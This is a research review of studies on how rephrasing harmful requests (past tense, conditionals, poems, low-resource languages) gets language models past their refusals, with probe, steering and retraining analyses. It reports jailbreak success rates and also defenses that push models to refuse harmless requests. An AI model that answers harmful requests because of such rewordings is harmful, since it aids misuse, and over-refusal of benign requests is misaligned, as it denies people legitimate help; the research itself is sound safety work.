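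Most of the past-tense effect on Gemma comes from phrasing the request as a question. Changing a command into a present-tense question accounts for 11 of the 17 harmful answers, and changing the tense accounts for the other six. Gemma also refused 25 harmless requests when they were phrased as commands but only eight when they were phrased as conditionals, so the conditional form made it more likely to answer in general.

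The main comparison by Klerings and colleagues used 16 models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A harmful request counted as successful if WildGuard, an open safety classifier, classified at least one of ten replies as both compliant and harmful. On every model, the conditional form had the highest success rate, exceeding that of commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). The effect held on all 16 models when the researchers resampled the prompts 10,000 times and reselected the most successful form each time. The gap grew with model size in three of the eight families, so larger models were not reliably safer.

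Ten tries make the gap look larger than it would in a single conversation. If a model answers a request with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one answer in ten is:

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

With ten tries, a rise in $p$ from 1% to 10% therefore raises the measured rate from about 10% to 65%. On Gemma-2 2B, the worst grammatical form raised the measured rate by 60 percentage points with ten tries but by 24 with one.

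The grader, WildGuard, is unlikely to have created the effect. The researchers labelled 120 replies and agreed with WildGuard on 91.7% of them. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled the reply a refusal and the researchers labelled it compliance, so WildGuard probably undercounted harmful answers. It is less certain that the rewritten requests were equivalent. A hypothetical question about what someone might do is less clearly a request for help than a command is, even if both can produce the same dangerous reply.

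### From steady accuracy to intact recognition

Klerings and colleagues trained their probe only on commands, then tested it on the held-out 30% of requests in all eight forms. Accuracy was around 70% throughout, which they took to mean that the models' ability to represent harm was largely intact.

The design avoids the main phrasing problem with training a probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, which is that the probe may learn to tell commands from questions. Both training classes consisted of commands, and each test set used a single form for both classes. The steady accuracy shows that whatever separated the classes among commands separated them about as well in the other forms. It does not show that this was harm, or that the model represented the harm in the particular requests it answered.

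The measurement is also fairly imprecise. Thirty percent of 200 requests is 60, so at 70% accuracy the standard error on one held-out set is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{60}}\approx0.06$$

The error is 6 percentage points. Averaging over several splits of the data reduces the error, and so does using the same requests in every form, because an unusually hard request then affects every form. A collapse in accuracy would still have been obvious, but a drop of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

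The probe's accuracy can also stay the same despite a large change in what it detects. Suppose that it correctly labels 70% of harmful and 70% of harmless commands. If the conditional form moved every request towards the harmless side, the probe might correctly label 50% of the harmful requests and 90% of the harmless ones, and overall accuracy would still be 70%. One would expect this shift if conditional requests looked less harmful to the model. Klerings and colleagues report accuracy for the two classes together, so their result can't rule it out. Separate detection and false alarm rates for each form would show whether it occurred, as would the average harmfulness scores.

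Vocabulary is another possible explanation. Rewriting a request as a question usually preserves its main nouns and verbs, so a text-only baseline might have been just as steady across the eight forms. Klerings and colleagues did not test one. Matching the topics of the harmful and harmless requests makes the task harder for such a baseline, but not impossible. In an example from *JailbreakBench* (2024), the harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks for a description of businesses that misused charitable donations. Words such as "model" and "describe" could help separate the two without any understanding of harm. It is not known whether word counts would reach 70%, but this would be easy to test.

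The prompts themselves probably contribute to the 30% error rate. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which describes a different jailbreak detector, found that harmful prompts were harder to separate from JailbreakBench's harmless prompts than from ordinary ones. It suggests that many of these harmless prompts, such as one about disposing of hazardous medical waste, lie close to the safety boundary. In the grammar study, Qwen 2.5 7B refused JailbreakBench's harmless commands in 35% of attempts and Apertus 8B in 20%, although both refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands from another dataset. If a model represents a borderline request as harmful but the dataset labels it harmless, a probe that reads the model correctly will be scored as wrong.

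Errors on the harmful half matter more for the diagnosis, because the probe may have missed the same requests that the model answered. On Gemma-2 9B, the worst form added 25 points to the success rate. A probe that missed 30 of the 100 harmful requests could have missed every request that the model answered only because of the change of form. The probe's accuracy is therefore consistent with all of the new failures being recognition failures.

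This can't be the whole explanation for the most vulnerable models. Apertus 8B must have answered at least 71 of the 100 harmful requests in its worst grammatical form. If a probe on that model is 70% accurate and all its errors are on harmful requests, it misses 60 of them. That still leaves at least 11 requests that the model answered and the probe labelled harmful. If the errors are split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, there are at least 41. Some models must therefore answer a fair number of requests that the probe labels harmful, although vocabulary could still explain the labels.

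When a probe misses a harmful request, the model has not necessarily missed it too. Gemma-2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands, and Qwen 2.5 7B refused them in 99% of attempts. Yet the probes were no more accurate on commands than on other forms, so they presumably missed some harmful commands that the models reliably refused.

However, a model could refuse a command whose harm it represents only weakly if the imperative form itself makes refusal more likely. It would then answer the same request phrased as a conditional, and the requests that the probe misses would be the ones that the model answers when the grammar changes. The refusals of commands show that probe misses are poor evidence of recognition failure in general, but they can't show that the model strongly recognized the harm in the requests it later answered.

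Klerings and colleagues could settle much of this with data they already have by comparing the harmfulness scores of answered and refused requests within each form. There is some reason to expect a difference. Luo and colleagues' attention-based score separated harmful from harmless very well on plain versions of the same 200 JailbreakBench requests (AUROC 0.936), but the few harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered tended to score lower than those it refused.

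*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) shows one way to make the missing comparison. It scores each prompt on how clearly the updates from attention mark it as harmful, and on how strongly the updates from the MLP favour words of refusal over words of compliance. Some jailbreak prompts scored low on both. Others scored higher on harm but low on refusal. An average over all jailbreaks would have hidden the difference between these two groups, and a single accuracy figure could hide similar differences in the grammar experiment.

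### Amplifying a feature for commands

If models still recognize the harm, something else must be changing their refusals. Klerings and colleagues looked for it in Gemma-2 2B using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns a large set of directions and represents each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Researchers call each direction a feature, and another language model writes a short label for it based on the text that activates it.

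The search had three steps. First, the researchers measured the refusal signal $\mathcal{R}$, which is how far the hidden state at the final token extends along the refusal direction at layer 15. They used the direction that Arditi and colleagues had already extracted. Second, they calculated how much a small increase in each earlier feature would raise that signal:

$$RG_i = d_i\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{R}$$

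Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{R}$ is the change to the earlier hidden state that would raise $\mathcal{R}$ fastest. They averaged the result over harmful conditional requests that the model had answered, because those lie near the boundary where changing the hidden state could change the outcome. Third, they kept only features that were more active on commands than on conditionals in separate collections of ordinary sentences. From the 50 best candidates in each of layers 1 to 5, they picked those whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing.

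The most effective feature was in layer 5 and had a label about imperative verbs and commands. The researchers added it to the hidden states of all the non-imperative requests that Gemma had answered. Across the seven forms, Gemma had answered 97 harmful requests, and it refused all of them when the feature was amplified. Three randomly chosen features, added at the same strength, turned an average of 18% of these answers into refusals. The imperative feature also made Gemma refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on the form.

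Similar searches on two larger models found features with similar effects:

| Model | Feature label, in short | Harmful answers turned into refusals | Harmless answers turned into refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Imperative verbs and commands | 100% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 97.2% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Getting guidance or instructions | 98.2% | 43.6% |

Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a soft AND-gate, meaning that refusal requires both harm and a suitable grammatical form. The everyday requests, which the models almost never refused even though they were commands, fit this reading.

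A weighted sum with a threshold would behave in the same way. Suppose the model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 1, a harmful request contributes 0.9, and phrasing it as a command adds 0.2. The model then refuses the command, at 1.1, but answers the conditional version, at 0.9. A sensitive but harmless request might contribute 0.4, and an everyday one nothing. If steering adds 0.6 to the conditional versions, the harmful request reaches 1.5, the sensitive one reaches 1.0, exactly at the threshold, and the everyday one reaches only 0.6. These numbers reproduce the main pattern, including the refusal of about half of the harmless JailbreakBench requests. With a strict AND-gate, the model would have answered those harmless requests, unless it represented them as harmful too.

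In this example, the harm contribution is the same for every form, as Klerings and colleagues claim. But the steering results would look much the same if the conditional form also lowered that contribution, because a large enough contribution from the imperative feature could offset the decrease. The experiment therefore shows that features other than harm can trigger refusal, but not that the representation of harm stayed constant.

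Suppressing the feature gives a better idea of how much of the natural effect it explains. When the researchers subtracted it from harmful commands, Gemma complied with 23% of them, but mostly in a harmless way. For example, it turned a request for a blog post in favour of killing older people into a piece about how much the world would lose without them. Only 8% of the commands produced a harmful answer, compared with 24% when the same requests were written as conditionals. On these figures, removing the feature reproduces about a third of the effect of rewriting the request. Either other features matter too, or the rewriting changes something besides form.

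The perfect score for amplification is less informative. The researchers added the feature at every token of the prompt, at 1.5 times its maximum activation, whereas an ordinary command would probably activate it strongly at only a few tokens. They also chose the feature because it raises the refusal signal, so the random features, which were not chosen this way, are a weak comparison. A fairer control would use features that raise the refusal signal just as much but are unrelated to grammar. Another good test would copy the feature's values from the imperative version of a request into its conditional version, which would keep the change within the feature's natural range.

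It's also unclear whether the feature represents grammar. Klerings and colleagues caution that the automatic labels are only rough summaries. On Gemma, six other features, including two with labels about phrases that begin with "how to", turned more than 90% of the harmful answers into refusals. The labels on Qwen and Llama mention instructions and guidance. These features may represent that the user wants practical help, which commands express more plainly than hypothetical questions do. Gemma's results on the declarative form support this idea. It answered only two harmful requests in that form, which isn't a command but states what the user wants about as explicitly as a command does.

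Whether someone wants practical help is part of what makes a request harmful. A description of how a type of fraud works and a plan for committing it share a topic, but the plan is worse, mainly because it is meant to be used. If the conditional form keeps the model from recognizing that purpose, the model is partly failing to recognize harm, even if it still represents the topic as dangerous. A probe that responds mostly to topic would not detect the difference in purpose.

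### Removing tense-sensitive attention heads

There is separate causal evidence from an experiment that removes parts of the model instead of amplifying them. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, studied the past-tense jailbreak in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for *attention heads*, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. They compared requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past with requests that it refused in both, and picked out heads that mattered only for the first group. They then set the output of those heads to zero:

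| Model | Past-tense success rate | After removing the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 22% |

Removing random heads lowered the success rate by only one or two points. This experiment removes signals that the prompt itself produced, so it avoids the worry about unnaturally strong steering. Most of the attacks that had succeeded still worked, so the explanation is only partial.

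Park and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak bypasses refusal without stopping the model from recognising harm, but their own probes don't test this. They trained linear probes on individual heads in Llama to tell past-tense from present-tense prompts. The best reached about 77% accuracy, which is reasonable evidence that those heads carry information about tense. They base the claim about harm on Zhao and colleagues' earlier separation of harmfulness from refusal, which did not involve changes of tense.

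### Retraining with varied requests

Klerings and colleagues traced the problem to training data. They examined the user prompts in the datasets that developers had used to turn base models into the assistants Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3. Between 59% and 87% of the prompts ended with a command, depending on the training stage, and at least 96% used the active voice. A model trained on such data may learn to associate refusal with the grammatical forms that harmful requests usually take in that data.

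To test this, they trained three versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a sample of Tulu 3's training data. One version saw no safety examples. The second saw harmful requests with refusals, all phrased as commands, and the third saw such requests in a mixture of forms. Safety examples made up only 1% of the data. The table gives the percentage of JailbreakBench's harmful requests that each version answered at least once in ten tries:

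| Form | No safety examples | Imperative examples | Mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Declarative | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalised | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

After training on imperative examples alone, the model refused every harmful command but still answered 85% of harmful requests phrased as conditionals. Training on the mixed examples lowered that to 8%, with little change on tests of general ability. This is the study's best evidence that safety data can make refusal depend on grammatical form, because the three versions started from the same model and differed only in their safety examples.

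The mixed version did worse on commands, answering 23% of them. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the mixture contained fewer imperative safety examples and because the other 99% of the data, still mostly commands, taught the model to follow commands. They expect the effect to weaken with more training data, since they used only a tenth of the original dataset.

Even without any safety examples (first column), the model answered 90% of conditional requests but only 38% of commands. Biased safety data therefore can't explain the whole difference between forms, and some of it must come from pretraining or ordinary instruction data. The base model may have learned some refusals from its pretraining text, or questions may lead to more informative replies. Adding safety examples phrased as commands widened the gap from 52 to 85 points.

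The safety portions of the original Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 training data mixed commands and questions more evenly than the rest, yet both model families were still sensitive to grammatical form. Klerings and colleagues think the bias in the remaining data was too strong. That may be right, but in their own experiment, varied safety examples were enough to fix the problem for most forms even though the remaining data stayed the same. The original safety portions may lack conditionals and nominalisations, which the researchers did not count.

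Retraining also doesn't distinguish a decision failure from a recognition failure, since varied examples could have fixed either one. Running the centroid probe before and after retraining would help separate them. If refusals of conditional requests rose while the requests' harmfulness scores stayed the same, the change would have come from the link between recognition and refusal.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that training on targeted examples works against the past-tense attack but can make a model refuse more harmless requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refused past-tense requests. When refusals made up 2% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the model refused 6% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. At 5%, the attack stopped working altogether, but the model refused 22% of the harmless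 requests. ASGuard, the repair that Park and colleagues built around their tense-sensitive heads, cut the past-tense success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 8%, but it also raised refusals on a set of difficult harmless prompts from 28.9% to 66.8%.

### A defence that responds differently to commands

One result in the grammar study seems to conflict with its claim that the representation of harm is stable. Klerings and colleagues tested models with *circuit breakers*, a form of training that redirects the hidden states of harmful requests so that the model produces incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. The method depends on harmful requests sharing a representation whatever their wording. If they do, it should take effect on the same request in any grammatical form.

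In a Mistral 7B model and a Llama 8B model, harmful requests phrased as commands reliably set off the circuit breakers, while other grammatical forms mostly led to an ordinary refusal. The researchers suggest that the model may process different forms through different internal pathways.

The circuit breakers act as a second detector of harm, and their response depended on the grammatical form of the request. That weakens the case for one stable representation of harm. However, the breakers may have learned from training examples that were mostly commands, in which case they could miss the same harm in other forms, just as a probe can. The model evidently had enough information to refuse many of the other requests in the ordinary way. Comparing hidden states layer by layer for the same request in two forms would show where the pathways separate, if they do.

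Another defence, *deep alignment*, trains models to return to a refusal even after they have begun a harmful reply. It did little to reduce the effect of grammatical form. On Gemma-2 9B, the gap between commands and the worst form fell only from 25 to 19 points. The weakness therefore seems to involve more than the first few words of the reply.

### Poetry and prose on Qwen3-14B

Rewriting a request as a poem changes it much more than changing its grammatical form does. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,197 harmful prose prompts into poems. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems. They then used probes to find out why the rates differed.

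Their probes used attention weights, not hidden states, and did not measure harmfulness. Attention weights show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. For the first 50 tokens of each reply, the researchers measured attention to six kinds of token in the prompt, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. They averaged the results within each of three stages of the reply and four groups of layers, which gave 72 numbers per prompt.

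Linear probes on these numbers had two tasks:

| Probe task | Prompts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | All | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe answer | Prose | 67.3% | 0.709 |
| Safe or unsafe answer | Poems | 65.8% | 0.722 |

The first result shows that attention differs between poems and prose. This is unsurprising because the poems were on average 3.3 times longer and had different punctuation. A simple classifier could probably separate the two from the text alone. The other results show that the features contain modest information about whether the answer will be safe.

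Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that poems change how the model processes a prompt largely independently of its detection of harmful content. The probes can't support this claim about detection, because every prompt in the dataset was harmful and no probe had to separate a harmful poem from a harmless one. The probes for safe and unsafe answers don't test detection either, because a model could recognize the harm and still give an unsafe answer. The weak results on safety may also reflect how much the 72 averages leave out. The researchers kept only the strongest attention weight across the 40 heads in each layer, which could easily have hidden a few heads that mattered for refusal.

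Their experiments on the wording of the poems are more informative. In tests on 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, removing rhyme made the model refuse five poems that it had answered unsafely. Adding rhyme to prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers found that rhyme itself wasn't responsible. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced explicit words with milder synonyms. Moving the explicit vocabulary from the prose into the poems consistently changed the safety of the answers, whereas substituting fairly neutral words did not.

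The poems therefore differ from the prose in vocabulary as well as style, and DeepSeek was instructed to mask the original request. Qwen may have recognised the harm less often because metaphors concealed it, or it may have recognised the harm but not refused because the poems lacked the explicit words that usually trigger a refusal. Testing this would require harmless requests written as poems with the same kinds of metaphor, and a harm probe that could rank the harmful poems above them.

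## Harmful requests in languages the model knows poorly

Models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data, and three studies from 2026 disagree about whether they fail to recognize the harm or recognize it and fail to refuse. Aziz and colleagues concluded in June that models mostly represent the harm but do not act on it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, July 2026) found a readable harm signal in some languages where refusal is weak and almost none in others. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, September 2026) argued that the signal had looked intact only because the harmless comparison prompts were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. All three studies used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

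### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, such as English, Polish and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of it. Seven medium-resource languages, including Arabic and Hindi, each make up between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. The test set for each language had 572 harmful prompts, taken from AdvBench and two similar collections, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The prompts were translated with Google Translate.

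On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The size of the drop depended on the model:

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
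| Gemma-2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |

In Amharic and Yoruba, Qwen's refusals were almost unrelated to whether a prompt was harmful, which the averages don't show. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. This is hard to explain if the model recognised the harm and merely failed to refuse.

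### Scores that still separate but sit lower

Aziz and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at the last prompt token from the ten high-resource languages together. They used the layer where removing this direction reduced refusal most. Removing it there cut refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero on Qwen and below 15% on the other two models. They scaled the direction to length 1 before scoring prompts with it.

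The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and the weakest results in low-resource languages were still far above chance. AUROC was also high in some languages where the model refused few harmful prompts. A complete lack of information about harm therefore can't explain many of the failures to refuse.

However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages on all three models. As in the earlier numerical example, harmful prompts can still score higher than harmless ones even when the threshold no longer separates the two groups well.

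A lower starting score would also explain why these prompts need a bigger push before the model refuses. Adding $\lambda$ times the direction $v$ to a hidden state $h$ raises its score by exactly $\lambda$:

$$(h+\lambda v)\cdot v = h\cdot v+\lambda$$

If the model refuses once the score reaches 10, a French prompt at 9 needs $\lambda=1$ and a Khmer prompt at 6 needs $\lambda=4$. Aziz and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 3 and similarly found that refusal in lower-resource languages peaked at larger values of $\lambda$. This explanation assumes that the model starts refusing at the same score in every language, which they did not test. Even with the direction added, the model did not refuse some harmful prompts.

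### What a few labelled examples repaired

If only the threshold is wrong, a few labelled prompts in the new language should be enough to reset it. One or two examples per class often improved classification. With so few examples, keeping the high-resource direction and moving its threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the target language.

Aziz and colleagues then built a repair around a small classifier, which reads each prompt's hidden state along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction while the model runs. Otherwise it removes the direction. They compared this with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also steer a model differently depending on the prompt. The measure was *refusal selectivity*, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the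 percentage of harmless ones refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages:

| Method | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| New method, high-resource examples only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New method, plus 32 target-language examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, same data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
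| AdaSteer, same data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The main comparison, 54.5 against 33.6 and 6.8, slightly overstates the method's advantage, because neither competing method did better than the unmodified models. AdaSteer averaged 29.4 with its own released training data, so its score of 6.8 is partly due to how poorly it worked with the new data. The gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is a fairer measure, and it's still large for 64 labelled prompts per language.

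Adding the direction makes a model more likely to refuse any prompt, harmful or not, so the classifier has to select which prompts to refuse. The repair shows that an outside classifier can tell harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts in these languages. It does not show whether the model's own refusal mechanism could have used the same information.

The remaining failures differed between models. On Gemma, 93.7% were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. On Qwen, 67.8% were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly but the model answered even with the direction added. This happened to 52.1% of all the harmful Amharic prompts given to Qwen. A misplaced threshold alone would not produce that result, since the method had already raised the prompts' scores. However, the method added the direction at the same strength for every language, calculated from scores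 in high-resource languages, and this may have been too weak for the prompts with the lowest initial scores.

The method also worked on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful prompts in Indonesian and three related regional languages. Refusal rose from 6.0% to 68.1% on Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% on Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% on Llama. Native speakers wrote or edited some of the prompts, so the original result is unlikely to be just a side effect of machine translation. But the harmless prompts used to test the classifier on IndoSafety came from the Alpaca material, so the classifier may be separating the two sources rather than detecting harm.

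### The same question with hard negatives

Balani and Panda tested that weakness by training logistic regression probes on English prompts only, then applying them to translations into nine other languages. The scores therefore measure how well a boundary learned from English transfers to the other languages.

They did this under two conditions, each with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The easy condition set AdvBench against Alpaca. The hard condition used XSTest, where the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones in wording. A classifier that saw only the length of each prompt reached an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one, so length is little help with XSTest. For each condition, Balani and Panda read the layer that worked best in English. The results were:

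| Language | Resource level | Qwen 2.5 7B, easy | Qwen 2.5 7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
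| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In the easy condition, Qwen's results in low-resource languages look almost as good as its English results. In the hard condition, its scores fall to about 0.79 for Telugu (95% confidence interval 0.666 to 0.899) and Swahili (0.725 to 0.843), and close to chance for Amharic (0.496 to 0.601). The Amharic interval includes 0.5, so there is no firm evidence that the English probe detects harm in those prompts.

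The drop in score from the easy to the hard condition within one language could have several causes, because both the harmful and the harmless prompts change, and on Qwen the best layer moves from 13 to 23. Comparing languages within the hard condition avoids this problem because the prompts and the layer stay the same. English scores 0.997 in that condition, so the task itself isn't too difficult for a linear probe.

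Translation quality is a more serious worry. Balani and Panda used a small open translation model and checked its output by translating it back into English and measuring how many short strings of characters it shared with the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100. On Qwen, however, AUROC fell by 0.208 between the two conditions for Telugu, compared with 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Poor translation in general therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

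Mistranslation might still explain part of the result, because many XSTest prompts depend on an English word with two senses. A translator could render "sever my employment" with a verb that only means cutting something off, which would turn the harmless question into nonsense or a threat. Translating it back could easily restore "sever", so the overlap score would stay high despite the error. Prompts written by native speakers would avoid this problem.

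The *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens, could also cause the loss of AUROC. Qwen's uses 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, but only 1.07 in Mandarin. After Balani and Panda adjusted for translation quality, resource level still predicted the loss (partial correlation 0.70 on Qwen). When they also adjusted for token counts, the correlation fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. However, token counts alone don't explain the result for Hindi. On Qwen, Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic (5.34 against 5.16) but lost only 0.069 AUROC, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Nine languages are too few to determine the cause.

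Balani and Panda describe their 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. This is probably an error, since their numbers match XSTest's division into 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. If the description were accurate, the hard condition would compare two kinds of harmless prompt and would not test harm recognition.

### Where Minionese places the boundary

Ifebi and colleagues compared 18 languages in four tiers on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They paired each of 385 AdvBench requests with a harmless version of similar structure and length. For example, a letter "inciting violence" became one "encouraging peace". Besides plain translation, they tried three other ways of rewriting the text: mixing two languages, respelling the translation in a different script, and passing the text back and forth through a translator.

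Refusal broke down one tier before the probes did:

| Tier | Languages | Settings where the model mostly refused (Llama, Qwen, Aya) | Probe AUROC on plain translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80%, 80%, 75% | 0.85 or higher |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75%, 88%, 75% | 0.85 or higher |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31%, 50%, 31% | 0.85 or higher |
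| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | Mostly compliance on Aya (95% of settings) | Lower; near chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu |

A "setting" is one language combined with one rewriting method. The Tier 4 figure for Aya is puzzling, since the study also reports that only about 35% of plainly translated Tier 4 attacks succeeded on that model. The change between Tiers 2 and 3 appears on all three models and is better supported.

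Ifebi and colleagues attribute the Tier 3 failures to "subthreshold activation", meaning that the model represents harm too weakly along its refusal direction to trigger a refusal. They argue that in Tier 4 the representation of harm itself collapses. They acknowledge that their evidence for both claims is correlational because they did not change hidden states to see whether refusal returned.

Results for Swahili depend heavily on the choice of test. Qwen answered 96% of the harmful requests in plain Swahili. The Minionese probes scored 0.85 or above on Swahili, while Balani and Panda's transferred probe scored 0.786 on the same model. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe in each language, so their probes could pick up Swahili information that a boundary learned from English misses. But the two sides of their pairs also use sharply different vocabulary, so a probe trained within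 Swahili could learn the words for violence and peace without detecting whether a request is harmful. They report no text-only baseline, which would have been easy to run on the same pairs.

The results conflict more sharply for Yoruba, where Aziz and colleagues found performance well above chance but the Minionese probes score close to 0.5. Both studies tested Llama and Qwen, but Aziz and colleagues probed earlier layers and used Alpaca as the harmless class. The lower result is more likely due to the Minionese study's more closely matched harmless prompts, though the difference in layers could contribute.

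### Reading the token where refusal forms

Both direction-based studies use hidden states at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that the states group mainly by whether the model refuses. Balani and Panda say their probe targets harmfulness and cite that work to support their choice of token, but the finding suggests that a probe there would mainly detect refusal. Ifebi and colleagues also trained their probes on the last closing token.

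If scores at that token mostly reflect the model's inclination to refuse, the downward shift is just another measure of the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The risk is greater for Aziz and colleagues, who picked their layer by how much it affected refusal. Their high AUROC in languages with little refusal shows that the score reflects more than whether the model ultimately refuses. But it could still reflect a graded inclination to refuse, which could rank harmful prompts above harmless ones even when it is too weak to stop the model answering.

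Balani and Panda's hard condition has the same ambiguity. If a model refuses the harmful half of XSTest in English and answers the rest, a probe that detects refusal rather than harm would score very well. In Amharic, where the model refuses very little, the same probe would fail even if an earlier token still represented the harm. Balani and Panda did not record whether their models refused the prompts, so this can't be checked from their results.

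In one analysis, Ifebi and colleagues measured harm at the last instruction token and refusal after it. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal on Aya (correlation −0.79) and Llama (−0.68), but with a stronger one on Qwen (0.53). This suggests that a strong harm signal can occur without a strong refusal signal, but the relationship between the two was not consistent across models. Repeating the hard-negative test at the last instruction token would be an easy way to make progress.

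### Recognition, decision or calibration

A *calibration failure* occurs when a model scores harmful prompts above harmless ones within a language, but the scores lie in a range where the model does not refuse. It is a kind of decision failure, in which the scores of both classes fall together. If only the harmful prompts' scores fall, the model distinguishes the two classes less well, which is a partial recognition failure.

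AUROC is poor at telling these apart, because it changes very little until most of the gap has gone. If scores in both classes follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their averages differ by $\delta$, then:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. An AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of about 4.4 standard deviations, and 0.85 to about 1.5. A language whose AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.85 has therefore lost about two thirds of its separation, so AUROCs "mostly above 0.85" could reflect much weaker separation as well as a shift.

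Two of the studies tested the same Qwen model in several of the same languages, so their results can be set side by side:

| Language | Harmful prompts refused (Aziz and colleagues) | AUROC, easy negatives (Balani and Panda) | AUROC, hard negatives (Balani and Panda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 66.3% | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 0.991 | 0.786 |
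| Amharic | 4.4% | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Refusal rates fall along with the probe's results on hard negatives, while its results on easy negatives barely change. The two studies used different prompts and translators, and the same agreement would appear if the probe partly measured refusal. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that recognition of harm is intact in every language and only the threshold for refusing has changed.

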